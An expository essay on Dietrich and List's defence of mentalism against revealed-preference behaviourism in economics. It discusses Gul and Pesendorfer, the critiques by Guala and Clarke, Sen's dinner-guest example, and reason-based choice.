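# Dietrich and List on Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics

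## The behaviourist view of preferences and the mistakes Dietrich and List find in it

Economists explain what people do by ascribing preferences and beliefs to them. Mentalism and behaviourism are two views about what those ascriptions describe. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2016) introduce the dispute with the example of Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks. He wants coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and the office does not, so it is rational for him to go out.

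Economists express the same explanation in numbers. A utility function assigns a value to each outcome, a subjective probability function gives the probability Franz assigns to each state of the world, and an action is rational if no alternative has a higher expected utility. Suppose coffee gives him a utility of 10, the walk lowers his utility by 2, and he sees a 90 per cent chance of coffee at Starbucks and a 10 per cent chance in the office. Going out has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 and staying in has 0.1 × 10 = 1, so he goes.

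For a mentalist, the 10 and the 90 per cent stand, in simplified form, for real states of Franz, as real as electrons, which nobody observes directly either. For a behaviourist they only re-describe a pattern in what he does. They may be useful for keeping track of the pattern, but nothing further in Franz corresponds to them. (Behavioural economics is something else, despite the name: its practitioners want more psychology in economic models.)

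When the paper appeared, Dietrich worked at the Paris School of Economics and the French research organisation CNRS, and List held posts in government and philosophy at the London School of Economics. They defend mentalism in positive economics, which describes and predicts behaviour without recommending anything.

### Samuelson and revealed preference

Much of the discussion relies on the formal notions of a choice function and a preference ordering. A choice function specifies, for each menu of options, which option or options the agent would choose. A preference ordering ranks all the options from best to worst, with ties allowed. An ordering determines a choice function, because the agent chooses whatever ranks highest on each menu. Revealed preference theory instead starts from observed choices and derives preferences from them.

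The behaviourist view goes back to a 1938 article by the economist Paul Samuelson. Earlier theorists, notably Vilfredo Pareto and John Hicks, had already stopped treating utility as a quantity of pleasure and used only a ranking of options. According to Francesco Guala's *Preferences*, Samuelson wanted to go further and drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis". He took choice as basic and showed that the standard theory of consumer demand needs only one restriction on it. Under this restriction, called the weak axiom, a person who chooses one batch of goods over another does not also choose the second over the first.

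Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and a shopper spends $10 on four apples and three loaves when two apples and four loaves would also have cost $10. The next week loaves cost $3. If she now pays $14 for two apples and four loaves when the old basket would have cost $13, she has broken the axiom. Anyone with her receipts and the price lists can check this without asking what she enjoys.

Samuelson introduced the word "revealed" only in 1948, and historians disagree about how much of a behaviourist he was. Guala reports that Philippe Mongin thinks Samuelson never meant to replace the analysis of ranked utility, and that Ivan Moscati thinks he was never a committed behaviourist. Dietrich and List place him with Pareto and Milton Friedman among the pioneers of behaviourism in economics. The disagreement matters little to their argument, because their main target is more recent.

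### The case for a mindless economics

Behaviourism lost influence in psychology and linguistics after Noam Chomsky's 1959 attack on the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Children learning to talk rarely make certain mistakes that random trial and error would produce, and this is hard to explain without some inner processing. Many economists remained behaviourists, however, and two Princeton theorists, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2005), offered an especially radical defence. Their working paper *The Case for Mindless Economics*, which became a book chapter in 2008, argues against neuroeconomics, whose practitioners use evidence from psychology and brain science to judge economic models.

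The central argument of "The Case for Mindless Economics" starts from the observation that economists' data are data about choices. The economist Noah Smith quotes the relevant passages on his blog, Noahpinion, in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015). Suppose somebody proposes a new theory because of a brain scan or a questionnaire. The paper argues that if the theory yields new predictions about behaviour, economists can test it on choices, and the scan no longer matters. If it yields none, the change is "vacuous". Either way, "the testable implications of a theory are its content". The paper's example is the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how strongly someone dislikes gambles. It claims that economists can identify this coefficient only from choices, not from a physiological examination.

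Gul and Pesendorfer also argue from the division of labour between disciplines. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan reproduces on Econlib (2006), they say that economics and psychology each use abstractions suited to their own questions, so that even "trust" means different things in an economics exam and a psychology exam. They then imagine a researcher who finds that drug addicts' purchases satisfy the strong axiom of revealed preference (roughly, the weak axiom extended to chains of choices). The researcher concludes that addicts maximize a single utility function, that the brain therefore has no separate functions, and that the limbic system does not exist. Gul and Pesendorfer think it is just as absurd to refute an economic theory with evidence from the brain.

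The comparison is fair against some neuroeconomists but much weaker against psychology. As Caplan points out, economists make assumptions about subjective probabilities and psychologists test such assumptions, so the two fields share a subject and can contradict each other. Neuroscientists instead link mental states to physical ones. Caplan was tempted by the slogan "brainless, but not mindless", but decided that even this went too far, since brain evidence might help with details. Dietrich and List also distinguish the mind from the brain, and they reject both behaviourism and the most radical neuroeconomics.

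Dietrich and List extract three claims from the chapter and find an older form of behaviourism behind each. Gul and Pesendorfer's claim about evidence is that economists should test their theories only against people's choices. This resembles the psychological behaviourism of Ivan Pavlov and Skinner, who explained behaviour in terms of stimuli, responses and histories of reinforcement. If anything, those psychologists allowed themselves more evidence than Gul and Pesendorfer do.

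Gul and Pesendorfer hold that a theory's content is its implications for choice, so two theories with the same implications are the same theory. The counterpart of this view is the logical behaviourism of the Vienna Circle, Gilbert Ryle and some of Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. A logical behaviourist who says Franz believes that Starbucks has coffee is describing what Franz would do in various situations, not an inner state.

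Gul and Pesendorfer's claim about form is that every economic theory should represent choice behaviour, ideally by describing the agent as maximizing some quantity, called an objective function. John Watson, a methodological behaviourist, similarly wanted psychologists to study behaviour and leave inner processes out of their theories. Gul and Pesendorfer added the part about maximization. They also have views about welfare, which Dietrich and List set aside.

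### Four alleged mistakes

Dietrich and List object to the claim that choices are the only admissible evidence in economics, arguing that no science has a fixed evidence base. Better microscopes let people see what earlier generations could only speculate about, and physicists have learned to detect particles, such as the Higgs boson, that were once purely theoretical. Even if economists once tested their theories on choices alone, that is no reason to reject verbal reports or physiological measurements now.

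Gul and Pesendorfer can reply that their dilemma holds whatever instruments exist, because even a very good scanner's results matter to an economist only through predictions about choice. They can also simply define economics as the science of choice. The neuroeconomist Colin Camerer, answering them in *The case for mindful economics*, complains that nobody can debate a definition. Dietrich and List find such a stipulation ad hoc but accept that it is coherent.

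An experiment that Camerer describes, however, exposes a weakness in the dilemma. He and his colleagues studied ambiguity aversion, the dislike of bets with unknown odds. They estimated each person's aversion from choices about money and found that people with less of it had less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Extrapolating to no activity, they predicted a parameter of 0.85 for patients with damage there. The estimate from such patients' later choices was 0.82. The scans were therefore relevant, because they supplied a prediction about people whose choices the researchers had not yet observed, even though, as Gul and Pesendorfer could point out, the researchers used choices both to calibrate the measure and to confirm the prediction.

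Even if choices were the only evidence, it would not follow that economic theories are only about choices. Archaeologists dig up broken pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List say that treating the limits of the evidence as the limits of the theory conflates evidence with content.

On Noahpinion, Smith gives an example from finance. The standard formula for the price of an asset is p = E[mx], the expected value of m times x, where m reflects investors' preferences and x their expectations. Economists cannot tell from prices alone whether m or x changed, yet "investors became more averse to risk" and "investors formed irrational expectations" are different explanations. Smith suggests asking investors what they expect and checking whether their answers help to predict prices. Schipper makes the more general point in *How mindless is standard economics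 really?* that standard economics already has content that no general choice procedure can reveal, and that economists already use other evidence for it.

Gul and Pesendorfer can appeal to ordinary practice on this point. If a utility function *u* fits an agent's choices among gambles, then 2*u* + 5 fits exactly the same choices. Economists do not argue about which is correct, but treat the two as one theory in two notations. Dietrich and List accept this, but deny that all choice-equivalent theories differ only in notation. Their main counterexample is a dinner guest who passes over the largest apple.

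Someone might also infer the claim about content from the premise that whatever economists cannot observe does not exist. This is a fallacy. Nobody sees electrons, for example, but physicists see water vapour condense along an electron's path in a cloud chamber, and they accept electrons because the best theory of such traces includes them. Occam's razor, the maxim against postulating unnecessary entities, does not rule out such entities, because the explanation needs them.

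Gul and Pesendorfer probably do not commit this fallacy, though. Dietrich and List offer it only as one way of reaching the claim, and they later grant that the two men need not deny mental states in daily life. Gul and Pesendorfer exclude mental states from economic science. The electron example on its own refutes only the claim that there are no minds, not the claim that economists have no use for them.

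Finally, Dietrich and List criticize the demand that theories should show agents maximizing something. In Herbert Simon's 1956 theory of satisficing, the agent instead settles for an option that is good enough. For example, someone might go down a list of flats and take the first one under $900 a month. She would take a flat at $880 even if one at $800 were further down, but if the list were reversed, she would take the cheaper one. Her choice depends on the order of the list, so she is not choosing the lowest rent.

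Gul and Pesendorfer can still easily describe her as a maximizer, by saying that she is indifferent between all flats under $900 or that each further viewing is a burden to her. Camerer finds this flexibility the more interesting half of their case, and he agrees that economists can express a good deal of psychology in terms of preferences, beliefs and constraints. But he replies that at some point the translation gets so clumsy that it is easier to borrow concepts from psychology. Another problem is that if economists can rewrite any behaviour as maximization, the requirement of maximization rules nothing out and is more a convention about notation than a finding about people.

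Dietrich and List argue that research has to settle which form of theory explains behaviour best, and they do not claim that Simon was right. They compare this to the geometry of space, which research also settled. Immanuel Kant thought space had to be Euclidean, and Einstein's general relativity showed that he was wrong.

### Limits on evidence and limits on what exists

The paper's argument depends on a distinction between two theses, both called revealed preference. The epistemological thesis is that the only evidence for any theory in economics is agents' choices. The ontological thesis is about a theory's ontological commitments, meaning whatever must exist for the theory to be true. It restricts those commitments, or at least those that economists may take at face value, to choices and patterns of choice, which excludes mental states.

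Only the ontological thesis is behaviourist in Dietrich and List's sense, and the epistemological thesis does not imply it. An economist can use only receipts as evidence and still hold that the shopper's preferences caused the purchases, just as a physicist can use only cloud-chamber tracks and still believe in electrons. Dietrich and List find this reading in the term "revealed preference" itself, since behaviour that reveals a preference is evidence for something other than behaviour. Guala similarly distinguishes economists who think preferences are behaviour from those who think people manifest their preferences in behaviour.

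Guala also gives an example against simply identifying preferences with choices. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed, so he goes to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent believes that both are open and goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it. Their choices are the same, but their preferences differ. A behaviourist might answer that the difference will show up in other choices, because if both men are told that Vesuvio is open, only Tony will go there instead. But that answer depends on how the news changes Tony's beliefs. To infer his beliefs from his behaviour, an observer must already know his preferences, and Guala sees no satisfactory way out of this circle. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, lists this argument from belief as one of the two most common objections to the theory and argues against a recent attempt to revive it.

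Since the question about evidence and the question about existence are separate, Dietrich and List arrive at four possible positions.

| | Preferences and beliefs are only theoretical constructs | Preferences and beliefs correspond to something real |
|---|---|---|
| **Only choices count as evidence** | Radical behaviourism, the view of Gul and Pesendorfer | Mentalism with a narrow evidence base |
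| **Other evidence counts too** | Anti-realism about preferences with a wide evidence base | Mentalism with a wide evidence base, the view of Dietrich and List |

An economist at the lower left is willing to use questionnaires to improve a forecast but still regards the utility function as a calculating device. The mentalist at the upper right is more difficult for Gul and Pesendorfer. She tests her theories only on choices, as they recommend, and has no interest in therapy or brain scans, but she still thinks that her subjects have preferences. To refute her, Gul and Pesendorfer would need to show that preferences don't exist, or at least that economics shouldn't admit them, and they can't establish either by restricting the evidence.

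## The argument that preferences and beliefs are real mental states

Even if every argument for behaviourism fails, mentalism needs a reason in its favour. Dietrich and List look for one in economists' theories by asking what would have to exist for those theories to be true.

### The premises and the conclusion

Dietrich and List define a theory as a set of sentences together with its admissible models. The sentences are the theory's basic principles and everything that follows from them. In Newtonian physics, these are the three laws of motion, the law of gravitation and all their consequences. A model is an interpretation that makes all the sentences true. It specifies objects, with their properties and relations, and so describes one way the world could be if the theory held. The admissible models are those that remain after the theory's users exclude any that are formally correct but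 have nothing to do with the intended subject.

A theory's ontological commitments are whatever all its admissible models have in common. For example, some models of the usual axioms of arithmetic contain extra, "non-standard" numbers, but every model contains objects arranged like 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Arithmetic's ontological commitments therefore include such a series but not the extra numbers. Likewise, those of the standard theory of particle physics included the Higgs boson long before anyone detected one.

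Now take a tiny economic theory with a single axiom: from every menu M, the agent chooses the options that rank at least as high as everything else on M. In symbols,

C(M) = {x in M : x ≽ y for every y in M},

where C is the choice function and ≽ means "ranks at least as high as". Every model of this theory contains options, menus and choices, but it also has to contain the relation ≽, because the axiom mentions it. Dietrich and List call ≽ a mental-state construct, which is their term for a relation or function that plays the role of a preference or a belief in a theory. Utility functions and subjective probability functions are mental-state constructs too.

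Their argument has three premises:

1. The best theories of economic decision-making have some mental-state constructs among their ontological commitments.
2. In any normal science, the test of whether to treat something as real, at least provisionally, is whether it is among the ontological commitments of the best theories in the area, assuming there are no independent reasons to doubt those theories.
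3. Economics is a normal science.

Dietrich and List conclude that economists should treat the mental-state constructs in their best theories, at least provisionally, as corresponding to real phenomena, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories.

The conclusion that preferences and beliefs are real is provisional, because economists may one day replace the theories that commit them to it. A theory can also correspond only loosely to what it describes. A physicist's description of a planet leaves out most of the planet, and Franz can really want coffee without anything in him having the value 10.

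The first premise is easy to accept because it claims little. A behaviourist can agree that every model contains ≽ and add that ≽ is only shorthand for the agent's choices. Dietrich and List acknowledge that a commitment in this technical sense does not show that anything real corresponds to it. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether economic theories are good enough to believe, and whether anyone should believe in the unobservable parts of a good theory.

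### Whether economics has good enough theories

The philosopher Catherine Herfeld raised the first of these doubts with List in a 2016 interview, *In Favor of Mentalism in Economics*. She objects that economists' theories of choice may be the best available and still explain and predict poorly. If so, expected utility theory's record looks like the sort of independent reason for doubt that the argument allows for.

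List concedes that classical expected utility theory is too simple and that observations of human choices have arguably falsified it. But he points out that its successors still posit mental states. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more than equal gains. A worker who receives a $900 bonus may be pleased if she expected $500 and annoyed if she expected $1,000. People also distort probabilities. Prospect theory therefore changes the shape of the utility and probability functions, but one still represents how much the agent values outcomes and the other how likely she takes them to be.

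This is a good answer to the charge that rejecting expected utility theory means rejecting preferences too. It is less good against Herfeld's follow-up, that such theories do badly because the utilities and probability judgements in them do not exist. List replies that he expects any future theory of choice to attribute mental states to people, but the second premise concerns the best theories economists have now. He also accepts that nobody should take a poorly confirmed theory's commitments very seriously. The argument therefore supports the general claim that people have preferences and beliefs of some kind, which the rival theories share, much more strongly than it supports the claim that they have any particular utility function.

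Herfeld also suggests that economists mostly want to predict aggregates, such as how demand responds to price, and that individual deviations may cancel out. List replies that mentalism is a view only about explanations that treat somebody as an agent with aims. He thinks the dispute does not arise when a macroeconomist relates inflation to unemployment without mentioning anyone's aims.

### Whether to believe in what a good theory posits

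Economists could have a theory of choice that never made a wrong prediction and still not believe that the preferences in it exist. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, whom Dietrich and List quote, calls a theory empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true. A true theory must also be right about what nobody observes. An instrumentalist regards unobservables as useful constructs and needs only empirical adequacy. She can say that Franz behaves as if coffee had a utility of 10 for him without claiming that this utility is real.

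List answers with an argument from the success of science. If there were no Higgs boson, he asks, why would physicists explain so much by positing one? He quotes Hilary Putnam's remark that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". He thinks the same reasoning applies to preferences and beliefs that explain what people do.

This argument needs successes, but List has just conceded that the best-known theory of choice has many failures. Everyday predictions may be better evidence. Anyone who knows that Franz wants coffee can predict that he'll stay in if he learns that the office has some, and Dietrich and List describe decision theory as a scientific reconstruction of this everyday reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Hausman goes further, arguing that beliefs and preferences are part of "commonsense reality", like tables and chairs, and should not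 be classed with electrons. Dietrich and List agree that beliefs and preferences are real, but think that a sceptic deserves a further argument.

They also say that once somebody accepts a theory, there is no need to ask whether its commitments "really" exist. Van Fraassen would deny this, since he thinks a scientist can accept a theory without believing all of it. The second premise does not refute him, because it only describes how scientists normally proceed. It is more effective against an economist who believes in electrons but not in preferences, because he has to explain why economics should be different.

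List also objects that behaviourism cannot explain choices. If a preference for apples is only a tendency to choose apples, it cannot explain why somebody chooses them, just as gravity could not explain why two bodies attract each other if gravity were merely the fact that they do. Beck calls this the argument from causality and counts it as one of the two most common objections to revealed preference theory. Dietrich and List deliberately leave it out of their 2016 paper because they want to persuade economists who define their subject as the science of choice, and such economists may not be looking for deeper explanations.

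### From the role of a preference to a mental state

The formal argument's conclusion refers only to "real phenomena", so a critic could accept it and still deny that the phenomena are mental. Perhaps ≽ corresponds to some structure in the world that is systematically connected with Franz's choices but is not a state of his mind.

Dietrich and List reply that this misunderstands what mental states are. A belief represents the world from the agent's point of view, and a preference motivates the agent to act. According to functionalism, anything real that plays such a role is a mental state, whatever it is made of.

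However, Dietrich and List don't need to assume functionalism. They need only the weaker claim that playing the role indicates a mental state, roughly as a fever indicates an infection without being one. People who think that mental states also have a conscious side, which a description of their role leaves out, can accept this claim. Because indicators can mislead, the weaker claim gives economists a good reason to infer mental states but no guarantee that the inference is correct. This is another reason for the word "provisionally".

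### Guala's car buyer and hiring committee

Guala finds the functionalist step suspiciously easy. He asks why economists have argued about mental states for so long if they have been talking about them all along without knowing it. He thinks preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs. When we call salt soluble, we mean that it dissolves in water, which we can know without knowing any chemistry. Similarly, when we say that someone prefers one thing to another, we describe what he will do in certain circumstances, given his beliefs, and leave open the mechanism that makes him do it. A man who once got food poisoning from a pepperoni pizza might act on the same preference through three different mechanisms, refusing the next one out of disgust, a later one after thinking about it and another out of habit.

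Those mechanisms are all psychological, but Guala compares two cases of cyclic preference to show that they need not be. In the first, a car buyer compares cars X, Y and Z on comfort, speed and price. Weighing all three together is hard, so she takes the cars two at a time and picks whichever is better on most counts. In the second, the three members of a hiring committee each rank Smith, Jones and Brown, and university rules require the committee to compare the candidates in pairs and decide by majority vote.

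| Car buyer's criterion | Her ranking | Committee member | Member's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X, Y, Z | First | Smith, Jones, Brown |
| Speed | Z, X, Y | Second | Brown, Smith, Jones |
| Price | Y, Z, X | Third | Jones, Brown, Smith |

The buyer's preferences form a cycle because X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price. The committee's preferences form the same kind of cycle, with Smith beating Jones, Jones beating Brown and Brown beating Smith, each time by two votes to one. But the buyer's cycle comes from a mental shortcut and the committee's comes from a voting rule, so getting rid of the committee's cycle would mean changing the rule rather than presenting the candidates differently.

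Guala infers that preferences as such are not mental. Economists apply the theory of choice to firms and households, and biologists find that laboratory mice working for different kinds of water have well-behaved demand curves. He proposes the slogan "sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans" because the causes of choice differ from case to case.

List would not accept the committee as a counterexample, because he thinks organized groups can have beliefs and preferences. He and the philosopher Philip Pettit defended this view in *Group Agency* (2011). Economists model the firm as a utility-maximizing agent, and List suggests in Herfeld's interview that a commercial corporation may fit the textbook picture of the rational agent better than any human. If the best social science treats some groups as agents, by the reasoning of the second premise those groups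 really have beliefs and preferences. List means this in a thin, functional sense, and he denies that groups are conscious.

Guala anticipates this argument and says that it depends on a science of the mental that could explain the preferences of people, committees and crabs in a unified way. He doubts that any single theory will. But functionalists don't obviously need one, because they expect the underlying causes to vary and claim only that the states are alike in what they do. The committee's cycle also can't disqualify it from having preferences, since the car buyer has the same cycle.

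Guala is more convincing when he says that this kind of mentalism would make little difference to economists' work. Behavioural economists want their colleagues to study how people actually reach decisions, and a definition on which firms have minds gives nobody a reason to do that. Guala still agrees with Dietrich and List that preferences are real and help to cause behaviour. Their remaining disagreement is largely about what "mental" should mean, and neither answer supports behaviourism.

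### Why the mind is not replaceable by the brain

Dietrich and List accept supervenience, the thesis that the physical facts determine all the other facts, so that Franz's beliefs could not differ without some physical difference. They deny that explanatory reducibility, the thesis that the best explanation of everything is ultimately physical, follows from it. If preferences are real, a neuroscientist might expect to find them in the brain and to explain behaviour by studying them there. The most radical neuroeconomists hope to replace economic theories with accounts of brain processes. Dietrich and List think that this hope often depends on confusing the two theses.

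Their example is a cat that turns up in the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. One could try to explain this by tracing the stimuli that reached the cat, its neural responses and its muscle movements, or one could say that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. The second explanation is simpler and easier to adjust. If the cat smells food in the living room instead, its belief will change and it will go there, but nobody could work out the corresponding changes in the neural explanation.

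In the interview List adds the example of two London buses, the 19 and the 38, which share part of their route and then diverge. The drivers' instructions and intentions explain why. If the drivers swap buses or new drivers take over, this explanation still works, but a neuroscientist would have to start again with different brains. List grants that lower-level explanations are sometimes better. For instance, knowing what alcohol does to the brain helps explain how it changes someone's behaviour.

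### Clarke's objections

The mentalist thus wants to go beyond the behaviourist's claims about choices without going as far as the neuroscientist's claims about brains. Christopher Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, doubts that there is enough room for a position between the two.

His example is Eve, who gets a utility of 100 from hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 from a Beyoncé song, and who thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the top card of a deck is a diamond. One gamble gives her Beyoncé if the card is a diamond and Aerosmith otherwise. Its expected utility is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95. The reverse gamble has an expected utility of 85. Eve therefore ranks Aerosmith for certain first, then the first gamble, then the second, and Beyoncé for certain last.

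A functionalist takes the three numbers to be the values of three variables in Eve, and identifies the variables by their causes and effects. For example, spending time with Aerosmith fans raises the first, and learning more about the deck changes the third. Together, the three variables determine her choices. The functionalist does not say where in Eve they are or what they consist of.

A bare list of dispositions, by contrast, states what Eve would choose in each set of circumstances without mentioning utilities or probabilities. Clarke argues that the functionalist's hypothesis adds almost nothing to this list. Circumstances can affect Eve's choices only through her physical states. We can therefore collect all the physical states produced by the circumstances in which the functionalist says her utility for Aerosmith is 100, and label the collection "utility of 100 for Aerosmith". We can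 do the same for every other value and for the other two variables. The labels must fit, however miscellaneous the collections are, so anyone who accepts the list must also accept the utilities and probabilities.

The functionalist can object that a miscellaneous collection is not a genuine variable, just as "red solid or blue liquid" and "blue solid or red liquid" are not two values of a real quantity. But she then has to say what makes a variable genuine, and Clarke thinks this leads to a dilemma. If she sets no serious restriction, functionalism collapses into claims about inputs and outputs, which suit the behaviourist. If she requires, say, that all the states belonging to a variable occur in the same region of the brain, her view depends on the brain storing utilities locally, which is the kind of assumption functionalists wanted to avoid. Clarke only outlines the argument for the collapse,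 and expects it to need qualifications for hypotheses with many intermediate steps.

Clarke prefers a milder restriction, that a variable is genuine only if some intervention could, in principle, change its value. This leads to his second objection, that people's preferences would have to be extremely changeable. Something could plausibly have made Eve prefer Beyoncé. But if utilities are genuine variables that can take any values, then some intervention could give a shopper the ranking 100 apples, 2 apples, 3, 0, 1, 99, from best to worst. Another could make a voter rank a centrist first, a neo-Nazi second and a social democrat last, with a free-market liberal, a Stalinist and a Green in between. Clarke finds it implausible that anybody's choices are so malleable, and thinks economists should not have to take a view on the question.

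The second objection is the weaker of the two. A variable could have had a different value without being able to take every value in every combination with the others. A functionalist could say that utilities vary only within limits and still regard them as real.

The dilemma is harder to escape. Searches turned up no published reply to it by Dietrich or List. Beck, who counts Clarke among the recent defenders of revealed preference theory, defends functionalism about preferences without addressing the dilemma. But Beck does give a reason to think that economists can learn something about causes from utilities. Ascribing utilities and probabilities to someone rules out every decision mechanism that could not produce the whole range of choices those utilities and probabilities imply. Clarke could accept this, since a complete list of Eve's dispositions rules out the same mechanisms.

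## Why the same choices can have several explanations

Clarke's dilemma starts from a complete list of what Eve would choose in every set of circumstances. In very simple cases, such a list fixes someone's preferences, and a mentalist and a behaviourist seem to have nothing to disagree about in practice. Suppose a woman takes the apple from any menu that includes one, and takes a banana over a coconut. The only preference ordering that fits is apple, then banana, then coconut. Her choices from pairs are enough to determine this ordering, which in turn determines all her choices. Dietrich and List accept that in this case the question of what her preferences are, over and above her choices, is mainly metaphysical.

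Choices rarely have only one explanation. For there to be only one, a person must choose consistently and know what she will get, and the explanation must be an ordering of her options. If economists allow other kinds of explanation, even these choices fit more than one. She may pick an apple because she likes apples best, or because she takes whichever fruit comes first in the alphabet. The difference might only show when somebody offers her a choice between an avocado and a banana.

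Philosophers call this underdetermination, which occurs when incompatible theories fit the same evidence equally well. The choice between the utility functions *u* and 2*u* + 5 is a harmless example, unless economists use utilities to measure well-being. If Ann's utility for a holiday is 10 and Ben's is 100, their choices don't show that Ben would enjoy it more, because either scale could be doubled or halved and still fit the same choices. Many economists therefore refuse to make such comparisons.

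### The dinner guest

Dietrich and List take their main example from the economist Amartya Sen. A man takes the largest apple he can get when he is at home. As a guest at a dinner party, he is offered a large, a medium and a small apple, and he takes the medium one. If only the medium and small apples are left, he takes the small one.

The guest's choices violate contraction consistency, which requires that an agent who chooses an option from a menu still chooses it when other options are removed. In symbols, if x is in C(M), and N is a subset of M that contains x, then x is in C(N). The guest chooses the medium apple from {large, medium, small} but not from {medium, small}.

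No ordering of the apples can produce these choices. He takes the medium apple from the full menu, so it must rank at least as high as the small one. But he takes only the small apple from the shorter menu, so the small one must rank strictly above the medium one. These can't both be true, wherever the large apple ranks.

Dietrich and List think it would be a bad explanation to call the guest irrational. They appeal to the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity, by which interpreters should make people out to be as reasonable as the evidence allows. Several explanations are more charitable. The guest may follow a norm of politeness against taking the largest piece. He may not care about the norm itself but want the others to think well of him. Or he may have preferences over apples in particular contexts, so that a medium apple beside a large one is a different option from a medium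 apple beside a small one. All three explanations imply the same two choices.

More evidence could distinguish between these explanations. For example, we could observe what the guest chooses when he finds the three apples in the kitchen, where nobody can see him, while others still have to eat. We could also observe what he chooses when he dines with a host who admires a big appetite.

| Explanation | Alone in the kitchen | With the admiring host |
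|---|---|---|
| He follows a norm of leaving the largest for others | Takes the medium apple | Takes the medium apple |
| He wants esteem | Takes the large apple | Takes the large apple |
| He has preferences over apples-in-context | Depends on how he ranks apples in the kitchen | Depends on how he ranks apples at this table |

The kitchen test isn't conclusive, because some people think table manners apply only at the table. One could also ask the guest. But a guest who wants esteem has a motive to say he was just being polite, so his answer is more reliable if he gives it anonymously.

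Gul and Pesendorfer could reasonably reply that taking an apple in the kitchen is also a choice, so explanations that predict different choices there are different theories by their own standard. The guest's two choices show only that a few choices can fit several explanations, which hardly anybody denies. Dietrich and List need the stronger claim that explanations could imply the same choices in every situation and still not be equally true. They argue that the guest has different thoughts and experiences under each explanation, so he would describe himself differently if he answered truthfully. This will persuade only economists who already accept such descriptions as evidence, so the example depends on the earlier argument against restricting the evidence to choices.

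Dietrich and List also cite the decision theorist Peter Wakker's distinction between paramorphic and homeomorphic models. A paramorphic model describes behaviour correctly, but its processes don't match those that produce the behaviour. A homeomorphic model gets both right. Wakker accepts that a paramorphic model is good enough for predicting a limited set of phenomena that the economist has specified in advance. He prefers homeomorphic models because they are more likely to work in new situations or with new kinds of data. A behaviourist can appreciate this argument, since it is about making better predictions.

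If no evidence favours one rival explanation over another, Dietrich and List would apply Occam's razor and choose one that posits neither more nor less than the observations require. That would rule out explaining the guest's choices by eleven separate rules about apples. The razor is less useful for deciding between politeness and esteem, since each explanation posits a single motive.

### Reasons structures

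Dietrich and List explain choices by the properties of the options. Classical choice theory treats options as simple objects that the agent ranks. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, a companion paper in the same journal issue, Dietrich and List (2016) instead treat each option as a bundle of properties, only some of which the agent cares about. A shopper may care that a yoghurt is low in fat and ignore how many letters are on the label.

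Dietrich and List distinguish three kinds of property. An option property, such as being a small apple, depends only on the option. A context property, such as being at a dinner party, depends only on the context. A relational property, such as being the largest apple on offer, depends on both.

A reasons structure consists of a motivational salience function and a fundamental preference relation. The salience function assigns to each context K the set S(K) of properties that matter to the agent there. The preference relation, ≥, ranks bundles of properties. Let P(x, K) be the set of all the potentially relevant properties that option x has in context K. The agent then perceives x as

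x_K = P(x, K) ∩ S(K),

which is the set of those properties of x that matter to her in K. She chooses the options whose bundles rank highest:

C(K) = {x in K : x_K ≥ y_K for every y in K}.

For Sen's guest, an apple counts as polite if it is not larger than every other apple on offer. At dinner, he cares about size and politeness, and he ranks the bundles from best to worst: {large, polite}, {medium, polite}, {small, polite}, {large}, {medium}, {small}.

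| Apples on offer | How he perceives them | His choice |
|---|---|---|
| Large, medium, small | {large}, {medium, polite}, {small, polite} | Medium |
| Medium, small | {medium}, {small, polite} | Small |

The ranking of bundles never changes. Taking the medium apple is no longer polite once the large one is gone, although it is the same apple. The structure also predicts that he will take a large apple from a menu of two large apples and a medium one, because neither large apple is larger than every other apple.

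To explain the guest's behaviour at home, an economist must also assume that politeness doesn't matter to him there. Dietrich and List allow what matters to a person to vary only between contexts with different context properties, so the economist must be able to point to a difference, such as the absence of company at home.

Dietrich and List use this flexibility to separate two kinds of behaviour that violate the classical conditions. One of their characters, Weak-willed William, avoids taking the last fruit of its kind. Offered two small apples and one big banana, he politely takes an apple. When somebody adds a small chocolate-covered pear, its smell makes him forget his manners and he takes the banana. William's motivation changes with the context, which Dietrich and List associate with bounded rationality. A person who always cares about politeness has constant motives, but these concern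 how the options relate to the context. Dietrich and List regard this as a sophisticated form of rationality, whereas the classical theory treats both people simply as violating its conditions.

Reasons structures don't eliminate underdetermination. An economist could replace "polite" with "makes a good impression" in the guest's structure. If the same apples have both properties at every dinner party, the two structures imply the same choices there. Dietrich and List explicitly allow different properties to apply to exactly the same things, as "80 per cent fat-free" and "20 per cent fat" do. Their framework makes the rival explanations easier to state, but economists still need other evidence to choose between them.

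### The danger of explaining everything

A defender of the classical theory can question whether any of this is necessary, since she could count "a medium apple when a large one is available" and "a medium apple when it is the largest" as separate options. An ordering can then rank the first above a small apple and the second below one.

In his interview with Herfeld, List warns that the theory can become empty. If economists put a date and time on each option, no option occurs twice, so no later choice can conflict with an earlier one. Any sequence of choices then maximizes some preference ordering, and the theory rules nothing out.

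Herfeld objects that List's theory has the same problem, since an economist can always invent a property that supposedly mattered to the agent. List agrees that without restrictions on the properties, his framework can "explain" everything too. He thinks both theories need auxiliary assumptions, one about how to describe options and the other about which properties could plausibly motivate someone. Psychologists might supply some of these. For example, if people can't attend to more than three or four properties at once, economists can reject any explanation that requires a dozen.

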